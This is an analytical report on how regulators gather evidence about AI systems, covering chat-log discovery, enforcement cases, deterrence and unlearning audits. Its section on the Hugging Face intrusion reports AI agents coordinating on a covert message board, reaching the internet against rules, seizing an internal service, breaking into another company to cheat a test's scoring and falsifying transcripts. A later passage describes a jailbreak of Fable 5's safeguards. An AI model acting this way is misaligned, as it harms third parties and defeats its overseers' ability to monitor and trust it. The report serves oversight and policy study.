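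The two sides also argued about how many logs OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) starts its account with a request for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search for keywords and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work.

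On 7 November, Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She found that conversations that don't reproduce news articles are also relevant, because they bear on whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers or replaces them. The whole sample is also needed in any case about how often something happens. If a company hands over only the conversations it considers relevant, nobody can work out what share of the total they make up.

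In December, Wang refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought three safeguards were enough: the sample was a tiny part of OpenAI's tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying information, and a court order restricted the use of the material. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from wiretap targets, because the users had chosen to send their words to OpenAI.

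OpenAI said it had complied, under access controls meant to stop the Times from copying irrelevant conversations, and that it would keep objecting to uses that could harm users' privacy. It also said that Anthropic had been willing to produce five million conversations in another case, but that this set no precedent.

The sample has limits as evidence. It covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. People who delete their chats may well use ChatGPT differently from people who keep them.

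On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. The logs predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her finding that the witness OpenAI chose to answer for the company was not properly prepared and that his answers "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning.

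In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI misrepresented its ability to search its training data. They also allege that when OpenAI persuaded them to accept 20 million logs, it already had large collections of searchable logs with identifying details removed. A lawyer for several of the newspapers accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI had rejected a 2024 claim that it destroyed data in the case, saying the publishers could recover what they had lost by repeating their searches.

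The case shows that a court can obtain enormous numbers of chat logs despite a serious privacy objection, but Stein's ruling came more than two years after the lawsuit began. Regulators that can demand records themselves could be faster, but they should be careful in copying the privacy safeguards. If a regulator suspects that the lender's chatbot treats people differently because of their names, removing the names would remove the evidence unless the lender replaced each name with a label for the group it suggests. A random sample wouldn't help much with the financial adviser's agent, because the investigator needs the records of one particular transaction.

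### Who knew about the Hugging Face intrusion, and when

OpenAI was unusually well placed to work out what had happened in the Hugging Face case, because it had the models, the logs and its agents' written reasoning. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
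| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents in a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advise that the test can continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an internal service to fail. Staff find signs that somebody has taken control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents get onto the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
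| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert shows unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two days, and OpenAI worked out its role a week after the intrusion ended. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

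OpenAI and Hugging Face needed each other's evidence to work out what had happened. On 20 July, OpenAI found passwords for Hugging Face among files its agents had left in an outside account, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the passwords while dealing with its own incident. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

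OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't grasp the significance of the message board. OpenAI had full access to its own systems, several warnings and a victim's public announcement, but didn't connect them until 20 July. It is therefore hard to argue that better access alone would have brought an earlier response, and a regulator with the same records might also have missed the message board's significance.

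### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms and findings of METR's visits to OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, and joined them on a contract with METR.

The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, what the agents did and in what order, their reasoning, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June, when it says an agent first gained administrator control of the internal service, to 13 July, when it says the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened.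 Nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

The investigators were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI's premises. Their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data, so OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to resolve these and run more experiments. In their second report, the investigators said the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back again on 15 and 16 August and gave them much more data.

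On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added nearly 1,200 that it had found with a much simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped, so the total was about 1,300, and all of them included the agents' unedited reasoning. The investigators also had a copy of the message board.

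The investigators had both the transcripts and the message board, so they could check how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of that activity. Regulators could use this method whenever a company chooses which records to provide, although in this case both sets of records came from OpenAI.

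The records also had faults that the investigators couldn't repair. Most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, and none gave the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate it. Agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, all in tests that were easy to spot. Wijk and colleagues found no large-scale falsification but couldn't rule it out. Investigations of AI agents, like ordinary digital forensics, evidently have to allow for suspects who tamper with evidence.

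Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about four working weeks to read one of three million. The investigators had to give most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. This was awkward because Sol was one of the two models behind the intrusion. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could, but admit that they had to place substantial trust in these agents.

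Investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and Sol for nearly all the rest.

The investigators couldn't query that research model at all. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would do the same thing, or something worse, in a similar situation.

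OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some context about how it trained and used the research model. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report said so. They acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some decisions about the text, but they stand by their findings.

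The agreement did not cover many of the questions a regulator would most want to ask. The investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The agreement also excluded the agents' activity in May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and were not responsible for checking its claims.

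*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the limits of the investigation "terrifying". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the findings, calls OpenAI's provision of data and staff "an excellent precedent". Both judgements are reasonable. OpenAI let outsiders in during its own inquiry, gave them unedited transcripts, arranged conversations with nine researchers and twice extended the work when the outsiders pointed out gaps. It also had the security company CrowdStrike check key findings. But OpenAI was the subject of the inquiry, and it set the dates and could edit the result, and the questions needed its agreement.

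In July, before the visits began, METR had described what a full inquiry would need. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts or use the original test environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. In a still deeper inquiry, investigators would retrain models without parts of the data to see which parts had caused the behaviour. METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months and suggested that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

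The six-day inquiry at OpenAI was of the narrower kind. The investigators had most of the transcripts and could interview staff, but they couldn't run the main model or study its training. METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems have actually done (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Some of that information may still be obtainable, because OpenAI has locked the research model away but has not said that it deleted it. A regulator with the power to demand access, such as the Commission if the AI Act covers the model, could still ask to run the experiments that the investigators couldn't.

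## How missing evidence shapes charges and penalties

The charges a regulator brings depend partly on what it can prove. Suppose the lender's chatbot steers people with foreign-sounding names towards worse loans. The regulator could charge the lender with discrimination and prove it with several thousand paired enquiries. If the lender advertised "fair advice for everyone", the regulator could call the advertisement misleading. If the lender never tested the chatbot for bias, that might be a breach too, and the regulator could prove it by showing that the lender has no test records. The regulator could also accuse the provider of training the model on prejudiced lending records, but it would probably need the training data to prove this, so it would be tempted to leave that charge out.

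If regulators generally choose this way, their cases should rest on evidence from outside the model.

### Five cases

| Case | How it came to light | Main charge | Main evidence | Time to a decision | Remedy and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid, United States | Reuters investigation, July 2020 | Using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards | Company documents, records of false matches | 11 years after first use, 3 after last use | Five-year ban, deletion of images and algorithms. Settled in December 2023 |
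| DoNotPay, United States | Public advertising | Deceptive claims about a "robot lawyer" | The advertising, and the lack of tests behind it | Up to 4 years | $193,000 and limits on advertising. Final since January 2025 |
| OpenAI, Italy | Data leak, March 2023 | Training without a legal basis, poor transparency, no age checks, unreported leak | The leak, public privacy notices, OpenAI's written answers | 4 months from launch to a block, 2 years to a fine | €15 million fine. Annulled in March 2026 |
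| Clearview AI, Europe | New York Times article, January 2020, then complaints | Collecting faces without a legal basis | Company's own claims, photos it sent to people who asked for their data | 2 to 4½ years after the article | About €90 million in fines in four EU countries, with no known payment. British case revived in 2025 |
| Grok, Europe | Sexualised images on X, around New Year 2026 | Poor assessment and control of risks | The images, X's risk reports, tests by Ofcom | None after 11 months | British, EU and French cases undecided |

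None of these five cases has depended on examining a model's weights or activations. They illustrate a pattern but can't prove it. They are famous partly because the harm or false claim was easy to see, so they were likely to fit the pattern. The cases that regulators dropped for lack of evidence would be a better test, but those seldom leave a public record.

The simplest case is DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC charged that the company had not tested whether the chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features. The agency therefore didn't need to know how the model worked, or even how often its advice was wrong. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

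Baltimore took a similar approach in March 2026, when it sued Elon Musk's company xAI under the city's consumer protection law for promoting its chatbot Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people (Insurance Journal, 2026). To win, the city has to compare the marketing with the images Grok produced, but it doesn't have to explain why the model produced them.

The case against Rite Aid depended on internal company documents. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain used software to compare shoppers' faces with a database of suspected shoplifters. Staff followed, searched and publicly accused customers because of false matches. Fortune (2023) reports that a Reuters investigation led Rite Aid to abandon the system. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya cited a company presentation that listed only one risk of expanding the system, "media attention and customer acceptance". Rite Aid had also trained staff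 to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

Some of the software's errors were obvious from its records, without examining the software itself. According to the FTC, it flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country, and false matches were more likely in areas where the largest group of residents was Black or Asian. Rite Aid "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations. Invision reported that the company described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores that had ended before the FTC began investigating. Because Rite Aid settled, no court decided who was right.

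Italy's case against OpenAI began with a bug that, on 20 March 2023, let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. Ten days later, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It eventually fined the company for the incident and other breaches, including training on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante could bring that charge without finding anyone's data inside the model, because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a company to be able to show that it complies. The authority could therefore ask OpenAI for its legal basis and judge the answer.

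The fine failed for a reason unrelated to evidence. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment normally leads cross-border cases. Ireland's authority took on that role for OpenAI in February 2024, but the Garante still issued its decision in November. PPC Land reports that a Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The title of the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) includes the phrase "One Fine, Zero Survivors", which is slightly too harsh because Italy also fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025.

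Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photos of faces from the internet and sells a search tool to police forces. After the New York Times wrote about it, Europeans asked the company what data it held on them, and some received their own photos in reply, which was nearly complete proof that Clearview had collected them. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in 2024. Britain also fined it about £7.5 million, but a tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that British data protection law didn't apply to the company. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back. Regulators have had more trouble reaching a company with no office in Europe than proving what it did.

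### Grok and the limits of easy evidence

The evidence against Grok was even more public. Users of X asked the chatbot to undress people in photos, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of minors, according to Engadget's *Baltimore sues xAI over Grok deepfakes*.

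Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, opened an investigation a week later, and sent legally binding demands for information the week after that (Ofcom, 2026). In February it announced that its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts and devices it controlled (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*). This black-box testing of a running product needed no special access, but because the announcement was public, X knew roughly when the tests would happen.

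In the EU, the main charge concerns paperwork. The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report beforehand (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) notes that X has produced three annual risk reports and that none mentions Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If she is right, the Commission could prove much of its case from documents it already has.

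Even abundant public evidence doesn't guarantee a quick decision, and both cases were still undecided in early December 2026. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content so that it could move faster, and said it was still gathering evidence (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026)). Part of the delay is procedural, since Ofcom says it must issue provisional findings, let X respond in full, and then make a final decision that will hold up if X challenges it.

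The Commission opened a broad investigation of X in December 2023. Two years later it fined the company €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, all of which outsiders could see. It kept investigating X's recommendation system and extended that part of the case in January 2026. The Commission may have finished the visible charges first because the evidence was easier to get, but those charges may also have been simpler in law.

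The French investigation of X shows that prosecutors sometimes pursue the charge that is harder to prove. It began in January 2025 with suspicions that somebody had manipulated X's algorithm. That July, X said that the authorities had demanded access to the algorithm and real-time data on all posts, and that it had refused. Prosecutors added the sexualised images to the investigation in January 2026, raided X's Paris offices the next month, and asked judges in May to pursue both matters. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* that much of the evidence related to the charges is public. That is clearly true of the images but much less so of the alleged manipulation, which prosecutors kept pursuing after X refused access.

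The cases also have a simpler explanation than missing access, which is that regulators enforce rules about conduct and so bring cases about conduct, however much access they have. American consumer law prohibits companies from deceiving people or treating them unfairly, and European data protection law requires a legal basis for using their data. Showing that a company broke either law doesn't usually require examining a model's activations. This explanation fits DoNotPay best, since its advertising would have been misleading whatever was inside the model.

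### When having no evidence is the breach

Several of these charges are about something the company didn't do. DoNotPay hadn't tested its product. Rite Aid hadn't asked either of its suppliers how accurate the software was, and it had no procedure for tracking false matches. The FTC also objected that Rite Aid did many security checks of its suppliers orally and kept no supporting documents. The European Commission suspects X of failing to produce a risk report.

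Without a duty to test, a company that never measures its system's error rate is harder to convict than one that measures it and files the results. A duty to test solves this problem for regulators by making the missing results themselves a breach. It also gives companies a reason to create the records that an investigator will want later.

A company can satisfy a duty to test and still sell a harmful product, though. The lender could run a bias test every month, file the results, and keep offering worse loans to one group of customers. A charge about missing records would fail, and the regulator would have to prove discrimination instead. Penalties can also fail to reflect the harm. Two companies with the same gap in their records have committed the same breach, even if one falsely accused thousands of people and the other accused nobody.

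### When breaking a rule pays

A charge also has to lead to a penalty large enough to matter. Let G be what a company gains by breaking a rule, F the fine, and q the chance that the regulator both detects the breach and proves it. On money alone, breaking the rule pays when

G > q · F

A provider of general-purpose models with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of 3%, or €600 million, under the EU AI Act. If a breach is worth €100 million to the company, the fine deters it only if q is above 100/600, or about 17%.

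Fines also come years after the gain. If the company pays three years later and discounts future money at 10% a year, the fine is worth €600 million / 1.1³, or about €451 million, when the company decides whether to break the rule. The chance of detection and proof now has to exceed 22%.

That may sound easy to reach, but q is the product of several steps. Suppose the regulator has a 50% chance of noticing the breach, a 60% chance of opening a case if it notices, a 60% chance of proving it, and a 70% chance of winning the appeal. Then

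q = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.13

and the expected fine, after discounting, is about €57 million against a gain of €100 million. Raising the chance of noticing from 50% to 90% would lift q to just under 23%, barely enough. The appeal matters in the same way, since a regulator that loses 30% of its good cases on jurisdiction weakens deterrence as much as one that overlooks 30% of breaches.

Nobody knows the value of q, because nobody can count the breaches that regulators never discover. PPC Land cites official figures showing that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. In 2025, Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases and issued two fines totaling €47,000. These figures suggest that a company shouldn't expect a fine just because a regulator has opened a case. They aren't estimates of q, though, since many cases involve no breach or one that the company quickly corrects.

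Fines take even longer to collect. The privacy campaign group noyb said in September 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies. Much of the rest was under appeal, so the figure may reflect late payment more than fines that will never be paid. Companies still benefit from the delay, because at a discount rate of 10%, a fine paid after seven years costs about half as much as one paid immediately.

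Regulators also rarely impose the maximum penalty, and a company's gain from a breach is hard to estimate. OpenAI complained that Italy's fine was nearly twenty times its revenue there during the relevant period. If that revenue was all it gained, a 5% chance of punishment would have been enough to deter it. But OpenAI used the same training data for a model it sold around the world, so it may have gained much more from the alleged breach.

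The formula leaves out consequences that may matter more than the fine. Customers can leave, victims can sue, and executives can be investigated personally. French prosecutors want judges to place Elon Musk and X's former chief executive under formal investigation. Rite Aid switched off its system after a news report, and X announced limits on Grok's image editing on 14 January 2026, before any regulator had proved anything. Bad publicity seems to have worked much faster than fines in both cases, although it works only when journalists can see the harm and readers care about it.

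The formula has other omissions that make the fine look more effective than it is. A company may keep the customers and the technical lead it gained from a breach long after it has paid the fine. Some companies never make this calculation, because nobody asked whether the product was safe. The formula also leaves out harm to other people. A fine paid to the state doesn't help a shopper whom staff accused of theft in front of her family, and it can't retrieve a sexualised image of a child that strangers have already copied.

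### Which remedies a regulator can check

A regulator doesn't need access to model internals to check that a company has paid a fine, but it does need a way to make the company pay. When Clearview ignored the French order to delete people's data, the authority added a €5.2 million penalty for failing to prove compliance. Penalizing the missing evidence was sensible, but it only increased a debt that France had no obvious way to collect.

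Orders about conduct vary more in how easily compliance can be checked. Anyone can see whether DoNotPay still advertises its chatbot as equal to a lawyer. Ofcom's investigators found that some X accounts without age verification could still reach pornography. X changed its restrictions this year, immediately after Ofcom raised the problem, and Ofcom can repeat the test at any time to check the change.

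Outside tests can more easily prove that a limit on a model's outputs fails than that it works. After X restricted Grok in January, outside investigations soon found that the restrictions weren't fully effective. Even if 3,000 random attempts had all failed to produce a forbidden image, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 1,000. If users made 3 million requests in 11 days, as the estimate of 3 million images implies, that rate would produce about 3,000 forbidden images. Random attempts also wouldn't reflect how hard determined users would try to get around the restrictions.

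Regulators can't see some conduct from outside a company. In November 2026, X said that it had stopped training AI models on information about other people gathered by its agent, Grok Bot, after Ireland's data protection authority asked it to (EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026)). The agent works the same way for users whether or not X later trains on what it collects. The Irish authority would need records of the training data, or an employee willing to talk, to check X's claim.

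Withdrawal is the easiest remedy to check when a service runs on the company's servers. When OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, anyone in the country could confirm it by trying to log in. But OpenAI could have kept using the same model internally without anyone outside knowing. If a company has published a model's weights, withdrawing the official product doesn't remove the copies other people have downloaded.

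Rite Aid's five-year facial recognition ban is hard to check because a security camera looks the same whether or not software is matching faces. Rite Aid hadn't told customers about its earlier system and had discouraged staff from mentioning it. The order relies partly on people inside the company, including the chief executive, who must certify compliance every year. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, long before the ban would have ended.

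The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to destroy models as well as the data used to build them, so that the companies can't keep what they gained from misusing the data. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had built with its users' pictures. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the order against Rite Aid, the company had to delete its customers' photos and videos and "any data, models, or algorithms derived from" them.

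Even if a regulator watches a company delete a model, copies may survive on a supplier's server or an engineer's laptop. Access to the company's systems would reveal some copies, and backup records and sworn statements might reveal others. The regulator could also check whether a later product behaves suspiciously like the deleted model, but none of these methods can prove that every copy is gone.

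### Whether a model can prove that it has forgotten

Deleting a whole model is drastic if only some of its training data was unlawful. Computer scientists have therefore developed "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular data while keeping the rest of the model.

The most reliable way to remove data from a model is to retrain the model without it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the time this takes by dividing the training data into parts and training a smaller model on each. To remove someone's record, the company retrains only the model that used it. On two datasets this was 4.6 and 2.5 times as fast as retraining everything. But the company has to divide the data before training, so a provider can't use this method on a single large model it has already trained on all the data.

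Approximate methods of removing data adjust the finished model rather than retraining it, and it is hard to tell whether they worked. A natural test is whether the model still behaves as if it had seen the data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tried several versions of this test on models with up to 12 billion weights. In most settings, they barely beat random guessing at whether a text had been in the training data. A clean result is therefore very weak evidence that the provider removed a particular customer's records.

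Language models can also regain knowledge they had supposedly unlearned. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models that had been made to unlearn certain texts. When the unlearning methods were designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge, and 83% after the researchers compressed them by rounding each weight to four bits. A regulator that could only chat with the original version would have missed most of the remaining knowledge, but one with access to the weights could have run the compression test itself.

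Marking data in advance works better. Sommer, Song and colleagues proposed in *Athena* (2022) that people add a secret pattern to their data before a company collects it. If the model still reacts to the pattern after the company claims to have deleted the data, they have good evidence that the claim is false. This needs only black-box access, but it can't help people who didn't know that anyone would train on their data.

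Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that a dishonest provider can keep information it was supposed to remove and still pass both existing kinds of checks. One kind looks for planted patterns, and the other requires the provider to prove that it carried out the removal.

Even the full weights may not show whether a company trained its model on a disputed record. Training changes the weights in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, found that a batch without the record can produce almost the same change as a batch that includes it. A company could therefore present a false training history that omits the record but leads to nearly the same model. They concluded that an auditor has to check how the company trained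 the model, because the finished weights can't show whether it used the record.

Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues (2023) disputed part of this in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They proved that, under certain conditions, a training history can't be faked if the auditor requires an exact match at each step, and those conditions held at every step they sampled. They also found that small mismatches grew into clearly different models as training went on. This gives regulators some hope, but the check requires precise records of the company's training steps, and hardware differences can change the rounding enough to prevent an exact match.

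An outsider can sometimes detect that a company failed to delete data from a trained model, but can't confirm that a deletion worked. This remedy depends more than any other on access to internals, and training records are probably more useful than the weights. A regulator that suspects dishonesty might do better to order the company to retrain the model under supervision. That would be a severe penalty for one unlawful batch of data if the model cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

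### The case for acting afterwards

Despite these weaknesses, there is a good case for waiting until something goes wrong, and the best reason is that real harm is better evidence than a prediction. Before release, a regulator has to guess how millions of people will use a product. X's risk report badly underestimated the danger of child sexual abuse material, and a few days of real use showed what Grok would do.

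Regulators who act afterwards also leave harmless products alone. Suppose companies release 1,000 AI products, of which ten will cause serious harm. Checking them all beforehand at €200,000 each costs €200 million. Pursuing the ten afterwards at €5 million each costs €50 million, plus the harm they do before regulators stop them. If the early checks catch every bad product, they are worth the money only when the average harm per bad product exceeds €15 million. If they miss half, that figure rises to €35 million. Waiting is clearly cheaper for a faulty homework helper, but an early check is worth it for a system that could help somebody cause a disaster, even if the check often fails.

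The sum leaves out useful products that a slow approval process would delay or discourage, and counting them would strengthen the case for waiting. It also assumes that the regulator eventually finds all ten bad products. The regulator might never notice a small bias in loan offers, and then waiting would appear to save money only because the sum omits the harm.

Regulators can act quickly after the fact when they don't have to prove everything first. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT ten days after a data leak, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later with changes the Garante had asked for. The fine took another year and a half and was later overturned. X fixed its age checks after Ofcom raised concerns, without any formal finding. Temporary orders and direct requests deserve more credit than they get in arguments about maximum fines, although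 they work best on companies that want to stay in the market.

Finally, enforcement can turn a vague old rule into practical guidance. According to its court order, the FTC charged Rite Aid under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair practices that dates from 1938. Companies that use facial recognition can now read a list of practices the agency considers careless, such as using poor photos and untrained staff. The list isn't binding precedent, because Rite Aid settled. DoNotPay also settled, and the Rome court never reached the question of whether OpenAI's training was lawful, so other companies have learned much less about what judges will accept than about what regulators object to.

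Harm can also show legislators where an early rule is needed. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools began to apply on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the Grok scandal. Vergnolle questions whether a new ban was the best response when the Commission had not yet enforced existing rules.

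## Whether late enforcement is forced or chosen

Some governments check AI models before release. China requires it, British and American officials do it with the developers' consent, and in 2026 the White House began to influence who could use new models and when. If regulators usually wait because they can't see enough of the models, these governments should have had unusually good access to them. If they didn't, one of four other explanations may fit better: legislators wanted light rules in order to protect innovation, regulators lack staff and skill, there is no agreed definition of a safe model, or the technology changes faster than the rules.

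### Checks before release

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion to do a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

A February 2024 technical document sets the pass marks. Reviewers draw at least 4,000 random items from the training data, and 96% must be acceptable. The model answers at least 1,000 test questions, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The company can run this assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also questioned models directly, often about political topics.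 Under the Measures, companies must also explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors.

None of these tests requires access to a model's weights. With 1,000 answers, the standard error near the pass mark is about 1 percentage point, so the test will almost certainly catch a model that fails 15% of the time. It would very probably miss a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations. China can check early partly because the forbidden text it looks for is visible in the output.

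Britain's AISI gets more access to each model but has no power to stop a release. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had given AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), versions of their models with some safeguards switched off and non-public details of how the safeguards worked. Anthropic also provided live scores from its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. This grey-box access is enough for testers to mount a serious attack on the safeguards.

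The American framework is much harder to assess. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of hacking ability. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

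The order doesn't define "access", so it could cover anything from a chat window to the weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. In November it declined to release key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. AISI's work depends on whether companies in the scheme may still share models with foreign governments, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know if they may.

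### The recall of Fable 5 and the preview of GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government intervened far more drastically. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two versions of a model that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

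Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

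The order came three days after release, although people often cite this case as a government acting early. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, American officials, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. But the finding that triggered the recall came from another company's researchers. Access before release evidently doesn't remove the need to act afterwards, because outsiders will keep finding things that the testers missed or thought unimportant.

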